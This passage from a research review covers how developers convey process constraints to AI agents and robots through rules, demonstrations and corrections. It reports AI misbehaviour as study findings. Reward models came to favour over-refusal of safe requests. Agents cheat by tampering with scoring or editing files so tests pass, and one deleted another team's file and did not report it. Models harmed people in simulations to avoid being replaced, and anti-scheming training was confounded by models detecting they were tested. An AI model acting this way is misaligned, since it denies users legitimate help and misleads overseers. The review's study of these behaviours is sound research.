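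Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. Their own method breaks a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's request". A model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and training uses the total

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

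where R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model, each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality for each request, such as a polite refusal, a judgmental one, and one with forbidden content. They then minimized

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

averaged over pairs. This is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The rules thus reach the model as a score during training, without annotators first having to turn them into thousands of comparisons.

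People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the judge's instructions. The judge also had to be a strong model. The largest one got 93.6% of the statements right, and the smallest got 43.8%. Members of the research team then rated the trained models without knowing which was which:

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | Combined score (F1) |
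|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score weights the two kinds of error equally. A company with a hard limit against unsafe content would choose the model trained on human labels, even though that model refused far more safe requests.

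An earlier version of that model had refused every safe request in the test. The annotators knew the policy well and had labelled similar requests for months, but their instructions didn't say how often to include a bad refusal among the answers to a safe request. Only a third of the safe requests had one. The data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. These comparisons made up 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a low-ranked refusal to the answers for every safe request. This is a clear case of overgeneralization, and the remedy resembles C3PO's use of similar requests to which the feedback doesn't apply.

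### Correct steps and permitted steps

Sparrow's annotators judged conversations, and Wu and colleagues' annotators judged parts of an answer. Annotators can also judge each step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two main kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, while a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

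Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in school mathematics. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. But reducing faulty reasoning behind correct answers required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, their best system cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

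In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps. When a reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on outcomes, but the two had different training data. A smaller experiment kept the data the same and used a large reward model in place of the human annotators. There, step supervision did better than outcome supervision at every amount of data.

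These results support judging steps, but a correct step is not necessarily a permitted one. In the discount example:

| Step | Correct? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rounding in the discount function | Yes | Yes |
| Apply the discount twice by mistake | No | Yes |
| Edit an old migration file to make a test pass | Yes | No |

An annotator can't tell from the step alone whether an agent may edit a file, because that depends on a policy and sometimes on who gave permission. A mathematician, by contrast, can judge a step in a proof from the proof itself.

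The difference matters more as developers replace human judgments of steps with automatic ones, mainly to save money. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, so developers estimate this from how the task turns out. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed from a certain point, but 95% succeed after the agent edits the migration file. A judge trained on these estimates will label the edit a good step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge only on whether it predicts the outcome correctly, and the judge gets better at spotting bad steps as a by-product. This works when bad steps lead to bad outcomes, but a forbidden shortcut usually leads to a good outcome.

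*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against a process reward model, a learned judge of reasoning steps, can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. For process constraints, it is safer to check the rule itself, with a question such as "Did this command change a migration file on the main branch?", and to use an ordinary program for the check wherever possible.

### Specifications, constitutions and reasons

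AI companies now publish the policies behind much of this training. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It ranks instructions by authority, so some rules bind everyone while developers or users can change others. A comparison can't express which rules can be changed, or by whom. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of hard constraints but relies mainly on explained values and judgment. In it, Anthropic warns that a narrow rule may teach a model more than intended. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it should put protecting itself ahead of helping others.

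Some training methods now teach the model the policy itself. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) introduced one in *Deliberative Alignment*:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the policy. It reasons about how the policy applies and then answers.
2. A judge that also has the policy selects the good examples.
3. The researchers remove the policy from the request and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.
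4. Reinforcement learning continues, with a judge that knows the policy scoring the answers.

The model is trained on demonstrations in which someone applies a stated rule, and it learns to recall the rule. It became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A version whose safety training used only plain English also handled requests in other languages and in code.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a process constraint by teaching OpenAI's o3 a policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, most of them unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to real use, because the trained model more often suspected it was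 being tested, and the researchers showed that this suspicion reduced covert actions.

Two later experiments tested whether reasons help more than compliant examples alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), models read documents about their policy before training on examples. In one test, every model trained on the same examples of preferences among cheeses. Models whose documents explained these preferences by a liking for American products came to favour American things in general, while those whose documents cited affordability favoured cheap things, so the documents must have caused the difference. In simulated workplaces where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, the method reduced such behaviour in one open model from 54% to 7%, compared with 14% for deliberative alignment. Policies generalized better when they explained their rules, and specific guidance worked better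 than general guidance.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports a similar result from training its own models. Training on examples of a model behaving well in situations much like the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the same answers to include the model's reasons, the rate fell to 3%. The rewriting also made the examples richer in other ways, so the reasons may not explain all of the further drop.

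Reasoning in the training data can also do harm. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues prompted a model to cheat on tasks, discarded every answer that did cheat, and trained the model on the honest ones without the prompt. After training, the model cheated more than before. The reasoning that led to the honest answers often dwelt on cheating, but an annotator who checked only the answers would have approved every example.

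### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

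The rates are averages over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The tracker doesn't isolate the effect of any channel, because the companies use different mixtures of demonstrations, comparisons, written policies and automatic checks, and their models also differ in ability. Cheating rates vary widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that a company's published policy worked.

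Results also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with set rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. 茄子 (2026) gives cheating rates in *最新安全评估报告* from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, not only on how capable they are.

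What agents see while they work also affects their behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents were told that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected in the record.

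Training on a rejected answer makes the model less likely to produce something similar. But when other agents can read a rejected cheat in a shared record, it also shows them how to cheat, and labeling it as rejected does little to stop them from copying it. A team that catches an agent cheating should therefore remove the cheat from the record and state the rule it broke instead.

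## Choosing a channel by accuracy and effort

A team that has caught an agent cheating already knows which rule it broke, so stating the rule suits that case. In other cases, it may be easier to demonstrate what is wanted or correct the agent when something looks wrong. Most experiments test only one channel, so differences between their results could come from the tasks as well as the channels. A few studies avoid this by asking people to teach the same thing through different channels.

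### Telling and showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language and demonstration in an online game for pairs. The learner had eight seconds to collect objects, some of which added a point to the score while others subtracted one. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Only the teacher could see which ones were good. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to say which of the eight possible objects were good.

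The rule for good objects could depend on one property ("blue is good"), two ("filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes") or all three. In the first experiment, with 416 participants, learners understood the rule better when teachers used messages. More complex rules reduced accuracy in both channels, but less with messages, so the gap widened. The study's regression implies that messages multiplied a learner's odds of classifying an object correctly by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest.

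Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that only triangles are good. The evidence for this tendency is weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified hard rules on purpose. But the same error would matter for a process constraint with an exception. A simplified version of the migration rule might forbid edits to new files as well as old ones, or allow edits to both and leave the old files unprotected.

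The second experiment, with 568 participants, tested why language helped. Some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours, shapes or fills, so they had to describe particular objects by position, with messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". With a two-property rule, their learners did about as badly as learners who watched demonstrations. Even with a simple rule, these pairs scored lower over the whole game than pairs who used demonstrations. Hiding the properties had little effect on demonstrators, most of whom just played the round as well as possible.

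Language therefore helps most when the person can name what matters and the learner can recognize it. A teacher who couldn't see the properties was in a similar position to someone with a tacit constraint, who can tell acceptable work from unacceptable but can't describe the difference. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can see everything in a patch but may not know which part bothers them.

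Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had found a similar pattern with 164 pairs. In that version, objects were worth between −10 and 10 points depending on their colour and shape. The average final scores were:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw colours, shapes and values | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who could not see what the learner saw were no better than no teaching. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw.

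When the teacher saw everything, the two channels led to almost the same score, but learners learned different things. Those who watched demonstrations learned that circles were generally valuable but missed the differences between colours. Only those who received messages from fully informed teachers gave enough weight to the best combination of colour and shape. But many teachers who sent messages named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

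These results support writing rules that refer to things the agent can observe, as the migration rule does by referring to the main branch. An agent that can't check what a rule refers to is like a learner who receives a message about something they can't see.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) reports a related experiment with small neural networks instead of people. The teacher network was given the value of each colour and shape. It could send the student network either ten symbols from a language the two networks had to develop, or two examples of a good choice. Demonstration worked better with three colours and three shapes, but language worked better with four to six of each, and demonstration got worse as the number grew.

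Demonstration may have won more because training data was limited than because the task was easy. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 ways of assigning the values, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. The language pair did as well as the demonstration pair on those 29 and fell behind only on the rest, so it had probably memorized some of its messages.

The simulation also seems to contradict the experiments with people about teachers who know less, but the teachers in the two studies lacked different knowledge. When the teacher network had trained on very few cases, students that learned from demonstrations did no better than chance, while students that learned from language still did fairly well. These poorly trained networks may not have known the right choices, or which examples would be useful to show. The human teachers who could not see colours still knew which objects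 were good, so they could demonstrate perfectly. A person who can do a task well but can't explain it should probably demonstrate it, whereas someone who knows the rule but performs the task badly should state it.

### Labels, keyword rules and prompts

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways of telling a computer which online comments to remove. The 37 participants had no programming experience, and most were undergraduates. Each first sorted 100 YouTube comments on videos about gun control into those to keep and those to remove. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems:

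- **Labels:** They marked further comments "keep" or "remove", and a program learned from the marks. It chose comments it was unsure about.
- **Keyword rules:** They listed words and phrases, which they could combine with "and" and add exceptions to.
- **Prompts:** They described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 applied the description.

Keyword rules and prompts are both stated rules. A program applies keyword rules exactly as written, much like an automatic check on an agent's commands, while a language model has to interpret a prompt. A label is a verdict on a single case, and it conveys less than a correction because it doesn't show what would have been better.

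The researchers tested each filter on the 100 comments that the participant had sorted. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed, and precision is the share of removed comments that were really unwanted. The average differences after 15 minutes were:

| Comparison | Difference in recall | Difference in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus keyword rules | +0.23 | −0.02 (not significant) |
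| Prompts minus labels | +0.21 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Keyword rules minus labels | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.10 |

For a process constraint, recall would be the share of breaches that the learner recognizes. Low recall is a sign of undergeneralization. Precision would be the share of actions it treats as breaches that really are, so low precision is a sign of overgeneralization.

Overall accuracy was almost identical for all three systems, despite the higher recall of prompts. Participants wanted to remove an average of 35 of the 100 comments, so a gain of 0.23 in recall means that prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments than keyword rules did. For accuracy to stay the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more acceptable comments. This trade is worthwhile if missing a breach does more harm than blocking something acceptable. Participants disagreed about this,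 with one worried about ending up in an echo chamber and another preferring to lose some harmless comments.

On average, prompts reached 95% of their best combined score for precision and recall within five minutes, then stalled. The precision of both prompts and keyword rules levelled off or fell, partly because participants kept adding new categories of unwanted comments, which they found easier than narrowing existing ones. Some participants found that GPT-4 interpreted their descriptions too broadly and could not distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack. One pasted in an unwanted comment as an example, and the filter still did not remove it. Newer models may handle such cases better, but people would still have to put the distinction into words.

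Participants rated labelling as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other methods, even though they looked at an average of 133 comments with it, compared with 127 for keyword rules and 53 for prompts. A large number of easy decisions can be less tiring than a few difficult ones. Each method was easiest for a different kind of preference:

- Labels suited preferences that people felt but couldn't define.
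- Keyword rules suited specific topics or events, such as a recent bombing.
- Prompts suited preferences that were clear but general, such as removing calls for violence.

Labelling comments frustrated participants who already knew what they wanted. One complained about making dozens of small decisions instead of just stating the preference. Another couldn't find any comments that showed the problem they had in mind. The same participants also worried about filters learning accidental patterns, such as removing every comment that mentioned Texas. Participants had no clear favourite when asked which system they would use in real life.

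Filtering comments is only an analogue of constraining a process. A filter can judge a comment from its text alone, but whether a coding agent's edit is allowed may depend on what happened earlier, such as whether a test has run. Unwanted comments were also common in the study, while breaches of a process constraint may be rare. Suppose a check catches 80% of breaches and wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable actions. If 35% of actions are breaches, 81% of the actions it blocks are breaches. If only 1% of actions are breaches, the same check is right about only 7% of the actions it blocks. A developer who faces so many false alarms may well turn it off.

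### Measuring how hard a channel is to use

Researchers measure workload in several ways, which don't always give the same result. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Researchers also time how long people take. Sometimes they add a second task, such as pressing a key when a circle changes colour, and assume that people react more slowly when the main task takes up more of their attention.

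Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, used all three approaches with 144 people. Half of them taught a simulated spacecraft to land, and the other half taught a program to caption images. Everyone tried four ways of teaching:

| Type of interaction | Landing a spacecraft | Captioning an image |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Steer the craft with the keyboard | Type a caption |
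| Categorizing | Give a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a landing | Mark the parts of the image that best support a caption |

In both tasks, participants rated evaluating as the hardest and most frustrating method to use, and took longest over it. They generally found showing and categorizing easy. The researchers had expected showing to be difficult because it offers so many possible responses, but they suggest that people take shortcuts instead of considering every possible flight path or every word they know. In the spacecraft task, picking the better of two landings took longer than steering one.

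Koppol and colleagues group corrections with evaluating, but their participants marked the best part of a behaviour and never corrected anything, so the study doesn't show that corrections are hard. A person who corrects a system usually responds to the part that bothers them. A developer who undoes an edit, for example, doesn't first have to decide which of the other edits was best. The study does suggest that dividing a behaviour into parts and judging them is demanding, which matters for annotators who mark individual steps in an agent's log.

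The reaction times gave a different result from the ratings. In the captioning task, people reacted to the circle fastest while evaluating, which would normally mean evaluating was the least demanding interaction. In the spacecraft task, the only clear difference was that people reacted more slowly when steering than when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower interactions left people more time to respond to the circle. Steering may also have kept their eyes and fingers busy. Reaction time is a questionable way to compare interactions that differ so much in pace. The ratings and completion times at least agree with each other.

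The way a person demonstrates also matters. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm by guiding it with their hands, steering it with a joystick or making hand gestures that it copied. The robot then replayed each recording. Success rates and average demonstration times were:

| Method | Put a peg in a bowl | Touch a point with a probe | Wrap a cable |
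|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 88.0%, 17 seconds | 83.0%, 20 seconds | 58.1%, 24 seconds |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 seconds | 80.3%, 39 seconds | 53.1%, 65 seconds |
| Gestures | 92.7%, 38 seconds | 72.2%, 42 seconds | 48.8%, 75 seconds |

Hand guidance was the fastest method for every task, and every participant called it the easiest. The joystick required less physical effort but more thought, because users had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns. It still had the highest success rate on the peg task, which needed little turning.

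These figures measure how well the robot repeated a recording, not whether it could apply a constraint in a new situation. They also don't measure whether the robot followed constraints on how the task was done. The researchers asked participants to avoid touching the camera mount and to keep the cable in contact with the board, but they counted a cable trial as a success if the robot wrapped at least two full loops, even if it broke one of these constraints.

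Hand guidance did much worse against a more familiar tool. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods*, Maric, Zoric and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to connect dots on a whiteboard, either by guiding a robot arm or by drawing with a marker tracked by a camera system. The marker was about eight times faster and imposed about half the workload. Its lines were also more accurate and its pressure on the board steadier. But the system records only the marker, so people could not use it to show, for example, that the robot's elbow should stay away from a person nearby.

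In that study, the marker had the advantage on every scale of the workload questionnaire except performance, where a low score meant that people thought they had done well. Maric and colleagues suspect that some participants read this scale backwards because high marks are good in local schools. Averaging the scales into one number would hide such a mistake.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared demonstrations with questions about preferences. Twelve people answered a robot's questions about which of two simulated movements they preferred. Another 12, in an earlier study, had guided a robot arm by hand to correct what it had failed to learn. Physical demand scores averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the hand guidance. Overall workload scores were 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the hand guidance, but this difference was not statistically significant,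 and most of it disappeared when physical demand was excluded.

This is good evidence that answering questions takes less physical effort, but not that it takes much less mental effort. Both groups were small and came from separate studies. The earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), found little workload of any kind, perhaps because people had no time pressure, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. The scores also measure workload over a whole session, not the effort needed to convey one constraint.

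A small change to the questions helped more. When the robot told people which feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, they reported a lower workload and it learned more from their answers. Some participants still disliked concentrating on one feature because they wanted to balance it against the others. Simulations gave some support to their complaint. When the robot had to learn about only one feature, its performance rose over the first few questions and then fell, because the answers didn't show how much that feature mattered compared with the rest.

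### Counting the cost per constraint

Effort is easier to compare across channels when it is measured in the same unit. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used hours of human time, counting 750 labels an hour, or about five seconds each. At that rate, the five comparisons that could at best identify one rule out of 23 would take 24 seconds. But people may also have to wait for the questions. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the system took about 45 seconds to generate each one, and several participants complained about the wait. With that delay, the same five comparisons would take about four minutes.

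Whether teaching is worth the effort also depends on how often the task comes up. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses assumed rather than measured costs: 80 for a person to do a task, 10 for a robot to do it, and 50, 100 or 200 to teach the robot, depending on how hard the person finds the teaching. Teaching that costs 50 lowers the total cost the first time the robot does the task, teaching that costs 100 does so by the second time, and teaching that costs 200 by the third. Each failure adds 100, so a robot that fails one time in five costs an extra 20 per task on average, and the most expensive teaching doesn't lower the total cost until the fifth task.

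For process constraints, the developer's time falls into three parts: preparation before the agent starts, repetition of the rule, demonstration or correction, and watching the agent work. The cost of a channel is then

minutes per constraint = (preparation + repetition + watching) / constraints conveyed

where a constraint counts as conveyed only if the agent goes on to follow it. Suppose a developer has ten constraints for an agent that will do 40 tasks. All the figures below are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

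| | Stated rules | Demonstrations | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 8 rules × 10 minutes = 80 | Choosing suitable tasks = 40 | 0 |
| Repetition | 4 rewordings × 5 minutes = 20 | 8 recordings × 15 minutes = 120 | 10 corrections × 2 minutes = 20 |
| Watching | 40 quick checks × 30 seconds = 20 | 40 quick checks × 30 seconds = 20 | 40 close reviews × 5 minutes = 200 |
| Total minutes | 120 | 180 | 220 |
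| Constraints conveyed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Minutes per constraint | 20 | 45 | 44 |

Here rules take the least time. But if the developer would have reviewed every patch closely anyway, watching adds no time to any channel, and corrections take 4 minutes per constraint, compared with about 17 for rules and 40 for demonstrations. If the developer instead has eight past fixes that can serve as demonstrations, no recording is needed, and demonstrations take 15 minutes per constraint, compared with 20 for rules. So the fastest channel may be the one that uses work people already do.

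The calculation for corrections also assumes that the agent remembers them. If it forgets each one at the end of the task, and each of the five constraints comes up in eight of the 40 tasks, the developer has to make 40 corrections instead of ten, which takes 80 minutes on top of the reviews.

An average also doesn't show which constraints were conveyed. In the example, the developer could put only eight of the ten into words. Refining those eight rules further won't convey the other two, so it may be worth spending 44 minutes on a correction that does.

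Time is only part of the cost. The formula that Li and colleagues use for choosing a method also counts disagreement between what the system does and what the person wants. With corrections, at least one unwanted action or proposal has to come first. Suppose a correction takes c minutes, repairing the damage takes L minutes, and the agent has a probability p of breaking the constraint if nobody mentions it. Writing the rule takes w minutes and prevents the breach with probability s. Writing it in advance saves time if

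w < s × p × (c + L)

For the migration rule, w is 10 minutes, c is 2 and L is 300, because repairing several databases takes five hours. Even if the rule works only 60% of the time, it is worth writing when the chance of a breach is above about 5.5%. For an unwanted code comment that takes three minutes to remove, L is 3 and the right-hand side cannot exceed 5. Writing the rule would take 10 minutes, so waiting and correcting the comment takes less time. This can change if the constraint recurs, because the damage from later breaches adds to L.

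### Matching the channel to the constraint

In the table below, E marks a judgment that rests on an experiment, and I marks an inference from how the channel works. Much of the experimental evidence comes from games, comment filters and simulations rather than people giving instructions to coding agents, so even the cells marked E are a starting point for a team's own tests. Some constraints fit more than one row. For example, the migration rule has an exception, and breaking it has serious consequences.

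| Kind of constraint | Stated rule | Demonstration | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns one specific thing, such as a forbidden command | Good. People found keyword rules easiest for specific topics. (E) | Poor. The demonstrator may never have needed the command. (I) | Good if someone notices the breach. (I) |
| Combines several conditions that both sides can name | Good. Its advantage over demonstration grew with complexity. (E) | Weak. Learners tended to infer simpler rules. (E) | Slow. Each objection may reveal only one condition. (I) |
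| The person recognizes breaches but can't describe them | Weak. Language lost its advantage when teachers couldn't see the relevant properties. (E) | Fair. Teachers needed no description, but learners missed details. (E) | Promising. People found it easy to label single cases, though a label is not a correction. (I) |
| Requires an exact distance, force or speed | Weak unless the person knows the number. (I) | Good. The recording contains the amount. (I) | Good. Pushes moved a robot's path closer to the one people wanted. (E) |
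| Concerns the order of steps | Good. One sentence can give the order. (I) | Possible. A simulated agent learned such a rule when it had the right measurements. (E) | Fair. The person can name the step that came too early. (I) |
| Rarely matters but is costly to break | Good. The rule is in place before the first breach. (I) | Poor. A learner missed a ban that seldom affected the demonstrators. (E) | Poor unless the agent proposes its actions first. (I) |

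## Combining channels and testing whether the constraint got across

No channel in the table suits every kind of constraint, so a developer with several constraints usually needs more than one. The developer can say in one sentence whether a pattern in ten past fixes is a rule or a habit, and those same fixes can show how small a patch should be under the rule "keep patches small".

The standard way to combine channels is to multiply their evidence:

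P(θ | D, C, S) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(C | θ) × P(S | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is a guess about what the person wants, and P(θ) is how plausible it was before any teaching. The other terms are the chances that someone who wanted θ would have given these demonstrations D, corrections C and statements S. A guess scores well only if it fits all three. *MAVRL* (2026) combines feedback this way, using a separate probability model for each type, so nobody has to weight the types by hand.

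### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, turned all three kinds of feedback into pairs of better and worse paths. A demonstration should score higher than slightly altered copies of itself. A corrected stretch should score higher than both the robot's original stretch and altered copies of the correction. The path a person chose in a comparison should score higher than the other one. A neural network learns these scores with the same loss that language-model developers use for comparisons.

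The researchers first tested the mixture with 15 simulated people, who each gave six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to better paths than six pieces of one kind or three each of two kinds. The learning method was the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence for mixing kinds of feedback. Part of the benefit may come from timing, because the simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything, but each correction responded to what it had just learned.

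Mehta and Losey then had 15 people teach a real robot arm to carry a cup close to a table, to keep away from the user, or to scoop and pour. Five people taught each task, using the mixture and three existing methods, again with six interactions per method. The mixture led to better paths than all three existing methods for keeping away from the user, and than two of them on the other tasks. But the four methods used different learning algorithms, so the study can't show how much the mixture itself contributed.

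Participants did not find the mixture significantly easier to use. They preferred it to two of the alternatives, but those two took over 15 minutes, compared with about ten for the mixture. The same number of interactions can also require different amounts of effort, since guiding an arm through a whole task is more work than choosing between two paths.

### When the signals conflict

Multiplying evidence works badly if the learner misjudges how reliable a channel is. Suppose the developer writes "do not edit old migration files", but one of the past fixes offered as an example edits one. The agent starts out thinking that the rule is as likely to be real as not, and the written sentence makes it 50 times more likely. Without such a rule, the developer would have edited the file half the time. The agent's conclusion then depends on how often it thinks developers break their own rules by accident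 (all the figures are invented):

| Assumed rate of accidental breaches | Effect of the example on the odds | Probability that the rule is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Divides them by 5,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | Divides them by 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | Divides them by 5 | 91% |

An agent that overestimates the developer's consistency rejects a rule the developer wrote down, and would have done better without the example. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating people's reliability can badly damage what a robot learns. It recommends measuring reliability separately for each type of feedback.

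*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what a learner should do when two sources disagree because its model of the person is wrong. It recommends considering a broader range of possible goals, although this makes the learner more cautious and means it learns less from each source. An agent that can talk has an easier option, which is to ask, "This fix edits an old migration file. Was that a mistake or an exception?"

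The order of training matters too. Developers often train a model on demonstrations and then on comparisons, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that the model may forget whatever appeared only in the demonstrations. Another approach is to use different channels for different purposes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions work that uses one type of feedback for the objective and another for safety constraints. This suits hard limits, because a hundred comparisons that favour fast work then can't outweigh a rule about migration files.

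### Robots that name what they are unsure about

A robot can also use one channel to find the gaps in another. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks at how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but its distance from a laptop changes a lot, either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they weren't attending to it. The method represents this with a separate reliability for each feature:

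P(ξ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(ξ) )

θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how carefully they demonstrated it. When βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about θᵢ. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which a planner either pursued or ignored the feature. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations.

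Twelve people gave a real robot arm these extra demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot named the feature, showed the path it would currently take, or gave no guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned behaviour rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its path and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

Most of that difference came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it used the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for everything else. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, quality fell by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When they used the feature-specific weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still has a purpose, because that weighting is justified only with information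 about what people were attending to.

People who heard the name of one feature also became less consistent about the others. Similarly, if a coding agent asks a developer for examples of suitably small patches, the developer may pick fixes that are short but poorly tested, so the agent should learn only about size from them.

Average workload scores were 25.6 when the robot named the feature, 28.3 when it showed its path and 28.1 without guidance, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.480). Everyone had to give the same number of demonstrations, so nobody could save effort by finishing sooner. Five people preferred hearing the feature's name, five seeing the path and two no guidance. Some who liked seeing the path found it easier to correct something concrete. The study doesn't show that such questions uncover tacit constraints, because the researchers had told everyone about all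 four relevant features beforehand and the robot always named the right one.

Asking questions can also turn a vague correction into a precise rule. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes showed 18 people videos of a robot arm that spilled a drink, poured in the wrong place or passed too close to someone, and had them describe in one sentence how the arm should change. A program matched their words to known objects and constraints, then asked yes-or-no questions, starting with general ones ("Is this about the cup?") and ending with a complete constraint that included a distance or angle. It generally needed fewer questions than programs that used only the word matching or only the ordered questions, but vague sentences helped it less.

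### Demonstrations with stated constraints

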